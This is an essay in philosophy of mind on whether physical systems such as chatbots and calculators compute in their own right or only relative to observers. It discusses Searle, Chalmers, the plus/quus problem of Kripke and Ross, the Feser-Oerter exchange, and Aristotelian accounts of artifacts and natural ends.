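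In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. Physics turns each earlier state of the waterfall into a later one, but nobody can say what calculation this amounts to without knowing the physics in detail and how people encode the states as strings of digits. Anyone who claims that the waterfall plays chess needs a procedure for translating a position on the board into a state of the water, and another for translating the result into a move. Aaronson argues that if these procedures take as much work as finding the move without the waterfall, then the waterfall is not playing chess.

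This test depends on how much computation a translation takes, which mathematicians can study without asking whether anyone performs the translation or how anyone interprets the waterfall. A chatbot easily passes the test because turning typed words into numbers, and the resulting numbers back into words, takes a tiny fraction of the computation that the network does in between.

### The robust mapping account

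In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), the engineer Neal Anderson and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini look for a condition that directly excludes the trivial mappings. According to Kersten's (2026) review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, they call a description "weak" if it only maps physical states onto computational states and matches each computational step to a lawful physical change. A "robust" description also satisfies what they call physical-computational equivalence. Anderson and Piccinini explain in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* that this requires the physical states to carry exactly the same information about the course of the computation as the computational states do.

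If we know only that the automaton is in A, we can't tell whether it is at step 1, 3, 5 or 7. But if we know that the rock is in s3, we know that it is at step 3. The rock's state carries more information about the run than A does, so the mapping fails. The lazy machine fails too, because its marks preserve every input it has received, while the prime tester's state generally does not. A memory cell in an ordinary chip avoids this problem. Many slightly different voltages count as a 1, but they reveal almost nothing about how the 1 got there, because the circuit keeps pulling them back to the same level.

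According to Kersten, the book deals with an automaton construction inspired by Chalmers in this way and classifies it as merely weak. In *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Miłkowski considers whether someone could avoid the condition by declaring inconvenient physical states irrelevant. He thinks this looks unpromising because leaving out states could upset the match in information. Some choice about what to leave out is still necessary, because a computer that logs its users' questions holds more information about the past than the chatbot running on it. Anderson and Piccinini allow for this by letting one computation be embedded in a larger one, so that features that matter to the larger one can be irrelevant to the smaller.

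They also have a "strong" class, for systems that an agent could use to compute with inputs the agent chooses. They require a strong system to do all the computing itself, leaving none to whatever encodes the inputs or reads the outputs. But a system can compute without being strong. In their reply to Miłkowski, they say that a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to use could still be a genuine computing system, which directly denies premise 2.

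### Does relative mean observer-relative?

None of these accounts limits each object to a single computation. Chalmers grants that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense, since most things run several automata and we choose which one to talk about. But we don't choose whether a given description is true.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a system implements a program if, under a translation between the two, changing parts of the system has the effects that the program predicts. In one of their examples, a circuit checks whether two shapes match, then whether two faces match, and then whether the two answers agree. Another circuit checks the shapes but works out the final answer directly from all four items, so none of its parts holds the answer about the faces. We can still calculate that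 answer from the answer about the shapes and the final answer. Under this translation, the second circuit responds correctly to interventions, provided we allow "changing the answer about the shapes" to mean rewiring part of the circuit. Whether it implements the first circuit's procedure therefore depends on which translations and interventions we allow. Similar questions arise about trained networks.

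The philosopher André Curtis-Trudel thinks this kind of relativity is harmless and, in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the same object is one deck and fifty-two cards. The number depends on what we count, but this doesn't make counting trivial. Anderson and Piccinini agree about the cards but reject the parallel with Putnam's rock. They argue that each way of dividing the deck into parts has exactly one correct number, whereas Putnam's groupings capture nothing about the structure of the rock.

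Motion is another example. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, whether or not anyone is watching. *Searle's Wall* (2013) argues that Searle's charge against computation, if it worked, would also apply to motion and meaning, with results that nobody accepts. Preston, who is otherwise sympathetic to Searle, likewise distinguishes being relative to a framework, as velocity is, from depending on something people have done. Computation is relative to a description, but that does not support premise 2, which says that computation depends on people.

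### What happens to premise 2

Searle starts from the claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics and infers universal realizability from it, so tighter definitions of computation neither help nor hurt his argument. *Searle's Argument*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs the argument in the opposite order. If Searle had argued that way, Chalmers would have refuted him. In a later work that Preston quotes, Searle says that you can't use just any piece of circuitry as an and-gate, the basic circuit whose output is 1 only if both its inputs are. He therefore accepts that computers need a particular causal structure.

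Chalmers writes that implementation is objective "whether or not computational properties are intrinsic to physics", so his argument does not challenge Searle's main claim. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the labels we give to physical states, which may depend on us, from their causal structure, which does not. Implementation depends on the causal structure.

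Anderson and Piccinini compare the view that everything computes everything to the view that a block of marble already is every statue that someone could carve from it. They are right that carving makes a real difference, since it gives the marble a surface it did not have before. But that surface only gives the stone a certain shape. To be a statue of Hermes, it also needs a sculptor who meant it as Hermes, or people who take it that way. Searle could use the same comparison to argue that Chalmers has found only the structure of a computation, which still needs someone to intend it or treat it as one.

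Relabelling seems to support the view that computation depends on an observer. If we swap the 0s and 1s in a chip, each physical state carries exactly as much information as before, and the causes and effects are unchanged. Preston concludes that no further constraint on the definition can remove the need for someone to assign the digits. Anderson and Piccinini reply that claims of indeterminacy always rest on mappings that violate their condition. Swapping the labels doesn't seem to violate it, though they could answer that the labels are not part of the computation.

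So premise 2 is false if "performs a computation" means having the right causal structure, but it is not refuted if the phrase means processing symbols that someone has assigned. The phrase must have the same meaning in premise 1 for the argument to work, and this creates a problem for Searle's side. Suppose that chance produced a copy of the whole working machine, rather than just a chip holding a chatbot's weights as in the power-surge example, on an uninhabited planet where nobody had ever assigned any symbols. If an astronaut found the keyboard and typed a question, the machine would respond exactly as the original does. On the causal reading, it was an AI system all along. Searle would have to say that it became one only when the astronaut arrived, or perhaps that it inherits its symbols from the original's designers, although they have no connection with it. The first answer is consistent,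 but it makes premise 1 much less obvious than it looked, because the two racks in the chatbot and payroll example already differ in their causal structure before anyone interprets them.

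## Can physical facts settle which function a machine computes?

Even if Searle is wrong about symbols, and the voltages in a pocket calculator are numerals whether or not anyone reads them, we can still ask which function the calculator computes. Kripke and Ross argue that all the physical facts about it fit addition no better than they fit other functions, including some that nobody has ever wanted to compute. If they are right, the people who made the calculator or use it must settle which function it computes, and this supports premise 2 without relying on Searle.

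### Plus and quus

Kripke's example of such a function comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his book about a paradox in the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that 125 agrees with what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

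- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far fits both functions. If she meant quus all along, the answer that agrees with her past use of the word is 5.

*Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser 2013) describes how the obvious replies to Kripke's sceptic all fail. The speaker may say that she has always said "two plus two" and never "two quus two", but the sceptic is asking what she meant by "plus". She may remember telling herself that she meant plus and not quus, but the sceptic can reinterpret those words too. It doesn't help that most of us have added numbers above 57, because there is a largest number each of us has added, and the sceptic can raise the threshold beyond it. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what she meant, and Kripke writes that even an omniscient God could not find one.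 Kripke thinks the same puzzle arises for every word. "Green" might always have meant "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it.

### Stuck gears and fuses

Kripke also hinted in the book at an argument about machines, which he developed in unpublished lectures. Feser explains it in a blog post that draws on an article by the philosopher Jeff Buechner. An addition program gives an answer for every pair of numbers, however long. A machine has limited memory and a limited life, and its gears stick and its components melt. It therefore never matches the program perfectly, and people who say it runs the program are treating some of its behaviour as error.

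Kripke points out that a machine's output is a fault only relative to the program the machine is meant to run. Suppose an adding machine, after years of correct sums, prints 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. We would say it had broken, and if it is meant to add, 5 is a fault. But if it is meant to quadd, 5 is correct and 125 would have been the fault, so a stuck gear that produced the 5 would be working properly.

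Buechner adds that we can't avoid this problem by asking what the machine would have printed if it had not malfunctioned, because that question assumes we already know which outputs are malfunctions. Kripke claimed only that we can't get the answer from the machine, so the programmer could still tell us that she wanted addition.

A reader who commented on Feser's post gave the example of a fuse, which is designed to burn out. A thin wire that melts under too much current has failed if it belongs to a lamp, but has done its job if it is a fuse. The same goes for arithmetic. An adding circuit with room for eight binary digits can't represent a number above 255, so if it drops the extra digit, 200 + 100 comes out as 44. An engineer who wanted ordinary sums would call this an overflow error, while another using the same circuit for numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, would call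 it correct.

The computer formed by chance on an uninhabited planet had no programmer. If Kripke is right, it could not give a wrong answer, because nothing about it would make 125 the answer it *ought* to give to 68 + 57.

Kripke was arguing against the theory that the mind is a program running on the brain, which raises the question of whether something other than a programmer could settle which program the brain runs. Buechner rejects natural selection, because for any program it might have given us, there is another with the same survival value. Feser rejects God as the programmer, because the meaning of our thoughts would then be in God's mind rather than ours. Buechner also mentions a purpose in nature itself, which he doesn't favour but an Aristotelian can accept. That would help with brains, but Feser holds that computers, as artifacts, have no such purposes of their own.

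### Puppets that walk

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the philosopher James Ross used Kripke's idea to argue that human thought is partly immaterial. He claims that some thinking is determinate, meaning that there is a fact about exactly which function or form of reasoning it follows, and that no physical process is determinate in this way. He concludes that some thinking is not wholly a physical process. A perfectly predictable machine could still be indeterminate in Ross's sense, because the term does not refer to causes fixing their effects.

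Ross's examples of determinate thinking come from arithmetic and logic. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22. He thinks that the whole function is present in this one sum, and that it doesn't consist in all the answers she would give. A device that fetched each answer in a sealed envelope and handed it over unopened could give the same answers without adding.

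Ross's example from logic is *modus ponens*, the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". Arguments of this form are valid because the form cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q are. If there were no fact about whether a person was reasoning in this form or in another that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood, there would be no fact about whether her reasoning was valid. Ross concludes that anyone who believes in valid reasoning has to believe in determinate thoughts.

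To show that physical processes are different, Ross changes quus so that nobody will ever see it differ from addition. His function is x + y up to some enormous threshold and x + y + 1 beyond it. If the threshold lies beyond anything the machine will ever work out, all the machine's outputs fit both functions. Running it for longer would not settle which one it computes, and even an infinite series of outputs might not, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. Only the complete set of possible cases would rule out every rival function, and a machine cannot run both the cases it does and all those it might have run instead.

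Ross draws a stronger conclusion than Kripke's sceptic, who says there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross argues that if nothing makes it a case of adding rather than of some incompatible function, then "the machine never adds". He says it only simulates adding, in the way that puppets simulate walking, and that we use the same word because it reliably gives the results we get when we add. He compares it to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. He would presumably say that a chatbot that writes a correct proof simulates reasoning in the same sense.

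In a 2013 blog exchange with the physicist Robert Oerter, Feser interpreted the comparison more mildly. He took it to mean that a calculator does add, relative to the intentions of its designers and users, just as a puppet walks relative to the puppeteer. Oerter objects in *What Does Ross Say?* (2013) that Ross never mentions the designers' intentions and denies outright that the machine adds. Oerter seems to be right about the text, and the difference affects the argument about AI because premise 2 needs Feser's version. On Ross's version, no physical thing performs a computation for anybody, and premise 1 would have to say that an AI system is what it is because of the computation it simulates.

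### Only a gap in our knowledge?

Ross and his defenders have to show that the physical facts don't determine which function a machine computes, not just that we can't tell which one it is. The philosopher Peter Dillard raised this objection in a 2011 article, and Oerter (2013), in *Against Physicalism*, made the same point with data on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but it doesn't follow that no particular curve produced them.

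Oerter later imagined two identical lists of sums, one written by a person who is really adding and the other produced by a calculator. Any rival function that fits one list also fits the other. So if a limited set of outputs were evidence that the calculator is not adding, it would be equally good evidence that the person is not adding.

Feser replies that Dillard misses the point, since Kripke and Ross both say they are talking about the facts, not our evidence. He compares Ross to a geometry teacher who says there are no perfect circles in the material world. It would be absurd to answer that we might not have found one yet. Oerter responds that this tells us what Ross claims to have shown, not that he has shown it. That seems fair as far as outputs are concerned. Ross does say that describing the machine's innermost mechanisms would make no difference, but his illustrations are all about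 inputs and outputs. *More on the Ross/Feser argument (2013)* objects that Ross never considers looking inside the calculator.

*Ross revisited* (Dillard, 2014) uses a biological example. Mitosis is the process in which a cell nucleus divides into two with the same chromosomes. Dillard invents "schmitosis", which is exactly like mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then starts to produce nuclei with different chromosomes. Everything a cell has done so far fits both. But nobody would conclude that there is no fact about whether the cell is undergoing mitosis, or that mitosis must involve something immaterial.

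In *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, Feser (2017) accepts that mitosis is a real physical process, and adds that an Aristotelian would expect it to be more than the sum of its lower-level parts. But he denies that the case is parallel, because mitosis has no meaning. In his account, something is determinate if there is a fact about which of several possible meanings it has, and that question doesn't arise for a dividing cell.

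This reply implicitly concedes that a quus-like rival is not enough to make a physical process indeterminate, since schmitosis is such a rival and Feser doesn't think it makes mitosis indeterminate. To be indeterminate, the process must also carry a meaning. But then someone can say that an adding circuit works in a definite pattern, as cell division does, and that only the meaning of its numerals is in doubt. This would bring us back to Searle's argument about symbols, which doesn't need quus. Ross makes that point in his last footnote, where he says that machines don't add because they process signals, and only numbers can be added.

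### Inside the adding circuit

The most natural reaction to quus is to open the machine and look. A computer adds binary numbers column by column, as people do on paper. For each column, a small circuit takes in three binary digits, one from each number and one carried from the previous column, and produces a digit to write down and a digit to carry. An engineer can test all eight possible combinations. Adding longer numbers takes more copies of the same circuit. A machine that quadded would need an extra part that compared the inputs with 57 and changed the output to 5. A former programmer commenting on Feser's post says that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could certainly work out whether it was adding or quadding.

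Dillard made a similar objection in 2011. Computers are made of simple circuits called logic gates, such as the and-gate, and he argued that different kinds of gate have definite physical differences. Feser replies that whether a circuit is an and-gate or a different gate that is malfunctioning depends on the designer's intentions. The adding circuit with no extra part could be a badly assembled quadding machine.

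In November 2013, Oerter gave a fuller version of the objection, asking which facts are supposed to leave the function open. If they are only the facts we know, Ross has shown only that our knowledge is limited. If they are all the physical facts, they settle every output the machine will give or would have given, leaving aside quantum effects. Feser had pointed out that a wire might burn out, so we could not learn the actual output from the program. Oerter answered that a sufficiently detailed description of the machine would include the condition of the wire and so predict the failure. A computer that was going to fail in this way would be computing something like quaddition.

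Oerter can say that the physical facts always settle which function a machine computes, but then he has to accept that a machine never makes a mistake. A calculator with a bad wire would correctly compute the function defined by whatever it prints. That function is definite, but nobody would say that it is what the calculator is for, and few would say that it is what the calculator computes.

Feser's reply has a problem too. Suppose the adding circuit really is a quadding machine with a part left out. Then it is a broken quadding machine, and because it is broken, it adds. The designer's intention settles which function it is supposed to compute, but the wiring settles which one it computes. *Miscomputing Individualistically* makes a related distinction. A computer whose battery dies has malfunctioned, but it hasn't computed anything wrongly, because it isn't computing at all. So "malfunction"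 may always refer to somebody's purposes even if "compute" doesn't. Premise 2 is about what a thing *performs*, but Kripke's argument supports only the weaker claim that what a machine is *supposed* to perform is relative to someone.

Defenders of Kripke could answer that "what it does" is an idealisation, because the circuit adds only if it doesn't get too hot. But we can include the temperature in the description. The circuit may add between 0 and 70 degrees and do something else at 200. Our interests explain why we care about the lower range, but they don't make either statement true. What the circuit does is relative to temperature in the same way that a sleeping passenger's motion is relative to the track.

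### What the machine would have done

Ross says that the outputs that would distinguish addition from rival functions lie "beyond the actual", because the machine will never produce them. A natural reply appeals to dispositions, which are facts about how a thing would behave in circumstances that may never arise. Sugar that is never put in water is still soluble because of its structure. Likewise, the circuit's wiring disposes it to produce 125 for 68 + 57, even if no one ever enters that sum.

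Aristotelians seem to have reason to accept this reply, since they believe that things have real causal powers directed toward particular effects. Dillard makes this point against Ross, arguing that a match's tendency to produce flame and heat specifically makes it a determinate physical thing. Feser answers that a power can be directed toward something without being determinate, just as a vague word covers a range of meanings. He adds that forms in the material world are always limited and imperfect, and that only the intellect grasps them in a pure state, so a material thing can approximate a mathematical function but never fully realise it. Ross similarly accepts that benzene rings and carbon crystals are definite structures in nature, but denies that they are pure functions, because any description of them has to mention the kind of matter they consist of.

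This has some merit, but it doesn't make a calculator indeterminate between plus and quus. Feser may be right that nothing physical about an imperfect circle on a blackboard settles whether it is a circle or a polygon with a thousand sides, but it is definitely not a square. Similarly, the voltages in a chip never exactly match the engineer's diagram, but a working adding circuit has no tendency to print 5 for 68 + 57.

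Rival functions that differ from addition only far out of reach are harder to exclude. Ross puts his threshold at 10^40 years, longer than the universe is likely to last. Richard Wein, in a guest post on Oerter's blog, points out that a calculator can add numbers of that size today, so he moves the threshold to a number too big for the calculator to represent. The calculator then fits addition and its rival equally well, since it has no disposition to give either answer for a number it can't represent. Wein sees nothing remarkable in saying that the calculator realises both. Ross has to say that it realises neither, since he thinks realising one function excludes realising an incompatible one.

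So the physical facts seem to settle which finite function the machine has the structure to compute under stated conditions, but not which infinite function we should call its extension. This does little for premise 2, because a claim that a computer runs a chatbot or a payroll concerns inputs that the computer can take. The same kind of claim is harder to check for a network trained to add, because no engineer laid out an adding circuit in it.

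Dispositions do not account for mistakes. Someone who tends to forget the carried digit when tired is still adding, but badly. A list of that person's dispositions includes this tendency without marking it as an error, which is one of Kripke's reasons for denying that dispositions fix what a person means. For a machine, we can say that the designer determines what counts as an error and the wiring settles the rest, but it is less clear what to say about a person.

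### Hilda

If Ross is right, people add and calculators don't. In October 2013, Oerter objected that the argument applies equally to both. Everything we can observe about Hilda, an ordinary woman doing sums, fits both addition and rival functions, so by Ross's reasoning she doesn't add either. Oerter also accused Ross of a double standard for saying that a person's mistakes can be a sign that she is adding, while treating a possible wrong output in the remote future as a reason to deny that a machine adds.

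Feser replied by spelling out the argument. Formal thinking is determinate and no physical process is, so formal thinking is not a physical process. Machines are purely physical, as both sides agree, so they don't engage in formal thinking. People do engage in it, so they are not purely physical. To show that Hilda doesn't add, the argument would need the premise that she is purely physical, which is the question at issue. On 5 November, Oerter accepted this reply, withdrew the example and apologised.

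He was right to withdraw it, since Ross's position is consistent. But Feser's version shows that the contrast between Hilda and the calculator rests on the premise that human thought is determinate. Nobody could find the difference by comparing their answers. The conclusion of Feser's version is also that machines don't engage in *formal thinking*, so someone could accept the whole argument and still hold that a calculator computes sums without thinking about them.

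### Can anyone deny that we add?

Ross defends the premise that some thoughts have a determinate form by arguing that denying it is self-defeating. To claim that people only simulate adding, just as there are no perfect triangles in nature, someone has to know what real adding would be, so her thought must be of addition and not of some rival function. To define the rival function quus, Kripke has to grasp both quus and plus, and he himself insists that "plus", in its usual meaning, denotes a completely precise function. Feser adds that a person who argues that no thought has a determinate form relies on her argument being valid, but if her conclusion were true, no argument would ever really be valid.

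Kripke's sceptic originally aimed his doubts at people, so Ross needs a reason to exempt them. One possible reason is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, not made up of anything simpler. Kripke thought this reply desperate, because he could not see how a state of a finite mind could rule out every quus-like interpretation. Feser answers that Kripke is only expressing a preference for explaining meaning in terms of something else. He borrows the medieval scholastics' distinction between words and concepts. On this view, the word "triangle" is also a set of ink marks, which might have meant something else, but the concept of a triangle has no nature apart from being about triangles, so it cannot come to mean anything else. If every sign got its meaning from other signs, as words do in a dictionary, nothing would ever have a meaning, so Feser concludes that some signs must simply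 be their meanings.

The regress is a good reason to think that something has meaning without an interpreter, but to show that this thing is immaterial, Ross still needs his claim that no physical process is determinate. Anyone who is sure that people add, and equally sure that brains do all our thinking, can argue just as validly that at least one physical process is determinate. Ross would cite quus and similar functions as independent evidence against this conclusion, so the choice between the two arguments depends on how much those examples prove about physical things.

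Other critics think Ross asks too much of thought. According to Feser, the philosophers Willard Quine, Daniel Dennett and Bernard Williams in effect deny that our thoughts are ever perfectly determinate. Wein says he would neither affirm nor deny that people "really" square numbers. He thinks physical processes can produce all the speech, writing and conscious thought we observe, and that Ross never shows why we need "pure forms" as well. The word "simulate" suggests we are failing to do something, but we are failing only if the pure forms exist. Wein seems right that Ross owes us more here. To tell plus from quus, a person must be able to define them differently and give different answers to 68 + 57. It does not obviously follow that a single thought must exclude every rival function for infinitely many numbers. Feser would say the definitions and answers are just more words, which the sceptic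 can also reinterpret.

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to deny that there is a fact about what someone means and appeal to the community's practice instead. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when she uses it as the rest of her community does. Dillard offered a version of this, taken from Quine, in which people mean the same thing as long as they don't react to one another with blank stares or rolled eyes. Feser gives good counterexamples. "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue" sounds bizarre to beginners, but it is valid. "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining" gets approving nods, but it is invalid. These cases show that an argument's validity does not depend on how people react to it. They leave open whether agreement could fix what people mean by their words, which is what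 concerns Kripke.

The dispute about people also matters for premise 2. When we asked the programmer whether she meant her machine to add or to quadd, we assumed there was a fact about which function she had in mind. Kripke notes that the sceptic can ask the same question about her. If her thoughts are no more determinate than the machine's states, she can't give it a determinate function by intending one. So those who rely on Kripke for premise 2 have to exempt people from his scepticism. Ross does this by arguing that thought is partly immaterial, which Searle could not accept. Searle thinks brains produce meaningful thoughts through their ordinary biology, and if he is right, Ross is wrong that nothing physical can settle what a thought is about.

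## How do Aristotelian philosophers apply this to AI?

Feser uses both Searle's argument about symbols and Ross's argument about functions. He thinks that if nature has no forms or ends, as the founders of modern physics thought, then Searle is right that nothing in nature computes. But Feser thinks the founders were wrong, so he can agree with Searle about every machine anyone has built and still hold that a cell or a brain might compute in its own right.

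### The puzzle in Feser's 2016 paper

Feser argues for this in *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (Nova et Vetera, 2016). He begins by noting that philosophers, biologists, cognitive scientists and physicists routinely describe nature in terms of information, algorithms and software. If Searle is right, these descriptions explain nothing. According to the paper's abstract, which the blog Man Without Qualities reprinted, computation would then be a human artifact and not a natural kind, which is a class like gold or water that exists regardless of how people classify things.

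Feser thinks that Searle's naturalist critics, who believe that nature as science describes it is all there is, have failed to answer him. In *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a critic on the blog Stablecross quotes many of the steps in Feser's argument. Feser writes that no physicist or biologist would use the concept of a chair to explain a natural phenomenon, and that something chair-like produced by evolution would not be a chair. He thinks the same is true of things that resemble symbols. He accepts Chalmers's point that a system needs a certain physical structure to carry out a computation, but he agrees with Searle that the structure is not enough.

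But Feser also thinks Searle's argument is incomplete. In a passage that a reader quoted under Feser's 2017 blog post, he says Searle must also show that there are no good arguments *for* computation in nature. Feser believes there are some, because computational descriptions pick out what Dennett calls "real patterns". Roughly, a pattern is real if spotting it lets someone predict what a thing will do with far less effort than following every particle would take. A geneticist who reads DNA as coded instructions can predict which protein a cell will make, and this success would be surprising if the code were only a way of speaking.

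Feser also draws on John Mayfield, who writes about evolution as a kind of computation. Mayfield says that an algorithm must have an outcome, and that its instructions are therefore goal-oriented. Feser adds that if we can distinguish bugs from features in nature, as computer scientists do in programs, we can also distinguish software from hardware. Biologists seem to distinguish bugs from features when, for example, they call a mutation a copying error.

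Searle seems to have shown that nature contains no computation, while the success of computational science suggests that it does. Feser argues that the idea of a program revives the ideas of form and end, which Aristotle's followers called formal and final causes. A program resembles a form because different pieces of matter can take on the same organisation, and it resembles a thing with an end because its steps lead to an outcome. Galileo, Descartes, Boyle and Newton supposedly removed forms and ends from science. Anyone who agrees with them but describes a cell as running a program can place the form and the end only in the mind of the person giving the description, which is Searle's conclusion. But if the cell has a form and ends of its own, the description can be true of the cell itself.

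A reader of Feser's blog outlined the argument in much this way:

1. If nature has no forms or ends, nothing in nature computes except relative to an observer.
2. Some things in nature do compute, whoever observes them.
3. So nature has forms and ends.

Feser is more cautious than this outline suggests. He claims in his abstract only that *if* there is truth in computational approaches, an Aristotelian can account for it. Searle would reject step 2. He could accept that the patterns are real but deny that they are computations. For example, planetary orbits form a real pattern, which saves astronomers from tracking every particle, but the planets don't calculate their orbits.

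Step 1 assumes that we must choose between Aristotle and a nature without objective computation. The critic at Stablecross calls this a false dilemma. Monte Ransome Johnson, who reviewed Feser's *Aristotle's Revenge*, similarly complains that Feser defines the mechanical conception only as the opposite of what Aristotelians believe. Many philosophers take neither side. Chalmers, for example, thinks a chip's causal structure is an objective fact but doesn't appeal to substantial forms to explain it.

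Feser could reply that causal structure is what Aristotelians call form. This would fit his 2017 remark that people who think the brain or the universe is a computer are Aristotelians "whether you realize it or not". But chips have causal structure too, so a chip would then seem to compute as objectively as a cell does. To distinguish machines from organisms, he has to say that a chip's form is only accidental, and that claim depends on his general account of artifacts, not on anything about computation.

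The Stablecross critic argues that machines have goals too. A typical logic gate takes in two digits and gives out one, so it has a direction, from many possibilities to fewer. The critic concludes that every gate, and therefore every system of gates, is goal-oriented. This seems too quick, since two streams that join to form a river also go from more to fewer, and nobody thinks joining is their goal.

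### Calculators and robots

According to Johnson, Feser holds in *Aristotle's Revenge* that computation is intrinsic to physics. This conflicts with premise 2, which says that a thing performs a computation only relative to someone. On Feser's view, a brain or a genome might compute by nature, as a vine takes up water, while a laptop computes because people made it to, as a hammock holds up a sleeper. He doesn't conclude that the mind is a computer, since he agrees with Ross that no physical process amounts to formal thinking.

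*Popper contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) explains why machines are different. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that two computers can both work according to the rules of logic however much they differ physically, and that two computers can be almost physically identical even though only one of them works logically. He concluded that working logically is not a purely physical property, and that computers do it because human minds designed them to.

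Feser uses the example of a calculator. If someone presses "1 + 1 =", it shows "2" because of its electronics. It would still show "2" if people used "1 + 1 =" to mean "Does Grandma drive a Buick?" and "2" to mean "No, robots are stealing my luggage." The electronics produce the marks, but the marks are a correct sum only because of the meaning people give them.

A chatbot is similar in that its chip would multiply the same numbers whatever words they stood for. But it would be far harder to find a second meaning for everything a chatbot writes than for a single sum, so Feser's example is unusually easy to reinterpret. He could answer, as Searle would, that the usual interpretation works so well because people built the machine to fit it.

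Feser accepts that organisms can compute by nature, so he can accept only a narrower version of premise 2, that things with no natural tendency to compute do so only relative to someone. To apply this to a trained network, we would already have to know that the network has no such tendency, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. Searle's version avoids this circularity because it applies to everything, but Feser thinks it is true only if the mechanical conception of nature is true, and he rejects that conception.

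### Thoughts, sentences and clouds

Feser's 2023 essay takes a different approach to computers, comparing kinds of thing with kinds of meaning. Philosophers call the way a thought or sentence is *about* something its "intentionality", and Searle distinguishes three cases. The thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about the tower without anyone having to interpret it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. The written sentence is about the tower only because English speakers use those marks to express that thought, so its intentionality is derived. Dark clouds aren't about anything, but people have learned that they go together with rain and say they "mean" rain, as if the clouds carried a message. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and doesn't count it as a real kind.

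Feser matches each case with one of the Aristotelian categories. The cases share directedness. A thought is directed toward what it is about, and a vine toward growth and water, but only the thought's directedness is mental.

| Kind of thing | Example | Kind of meaning | Example | Source of the directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural substance | A liana vine | Intrinsic | A thought about the Eiffel Tower | Built in |
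| Artifact | Tarzan's hammock | Derived | A sentence about the Eiffel Tower | Somebody's purposes |
| Aggregate | The tangle of dead vines | As-if | Clouds that "mean" rain | None, only an appearance of it |

In both lists, the other two cases depend on the first. Without natural substances, there would be nothing to make hammocks from and nothing to fall into heaps. Without thoughts, nobody could give a sentence its meaning or speak as if clouds had one. Computers belong in the middle row of both lists because they are artifacts and, according to Searle, their symbols have only derived intentionality. Feser therefore thinks that an Aristotelian and Searle would both object to the idea that the mind is literally a computer, the Aristotelian because a human being is a natural substance and Searle because thoughts have intrinsic meaning.

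A chatbot's output fits the middle row well. Its English words get their meaning from the people who speak English, even though no person composed the sentences. Saying that the chatbot *wants* to help may be like saying that water wants to get to the bottom of the hill, which is Feser's example of as-if intentionality. So the same machine can be an artifact, produce text with derived meaning, and have only as-if desires.

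The parallel is illuminating, but it doesn't prove that anything with derived meaning is an artifact. Suppose the people of a village agree that a certain oak marks the boundary between two farms. The oak now has a derived meaning, but it is still a natural substance, because marking the boundary isn't what makes it an oak. The symbols in a network could likewise have derived meanings without making the network an artifact. To exclude this, Feser needs something like premise 1, which says that computing is what makes the thing an AI system.

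### What hearts are for

Searle and the Aristotelians disagree about living things. Searle argues that the heart is *for* pumping only because we value survival. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he imagines people who think the most important thing in the world is to glorify God by making thumping noises. For them, the heart would do exactly what it does now, but its function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

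Searle supports this by pointing to the words we use when we talk about functions. Once we say what the heart is for, we can call a heart diseased or malfunctioning. We can't call one stone better than another until someone has a use for stones. He infers that the standard comes from us in both cases.

For an Aristotelian, the standard for judging a heart comes from the animal it belongs to. Pumping blood is what the heart contributes to the life of an animal with that substantial form, so a heart that stops pumping is defective whatever anyone values. The people Searle imagines, who think the heart is for making thumping noises, would be mistaken, just as they would be if they thought a vine's roots were for tripping people.

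In his 2023 essay, Feser draws support from Dennett, who has no sympathy with Aristotle or with Searle's intrinsic meaning. Dennett holds that if the physical facts are all the facts, nothing determines what our words mean or whether the heart's function is to pump blood. Feser takes this as a sign that natural ends and intrinsic meaning go together, because Dennett rejects both for the same reasons. But Searle is a counterexample, since he accepts that thoughts have intrinsic meaning and denies that organs have intrinsic functions. He could therefore not fully accept Feser's parallel in the table, because the first row requires natural ends as well as natural meaning.

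Feser thinks that Dennett's position is incoherent and that biologists can't do without the idea of an end. According to Johnson, Feser argues in *Aristotle's Revenge* that even natural selection involves ends. Kreider (2025), in *There is no paradox of evolution*, replies to an argument of this kind, in which Feser holds that the concept of reproduction can't be understood without ends, and so neither can the concept of life, which depends on it. Kreider thinks Feser has confused reproduction with replicability, the capacity to be copied. Selection can act on things that copy themselves, and what we call reproduction is the copying that selection has favoured. If Kreider is right, evolution can explain, without assuming that anything in nature has an end, why animals have hearts that pump. The explanation doesn't rely on people's values either, because it refers to the history of hearts.

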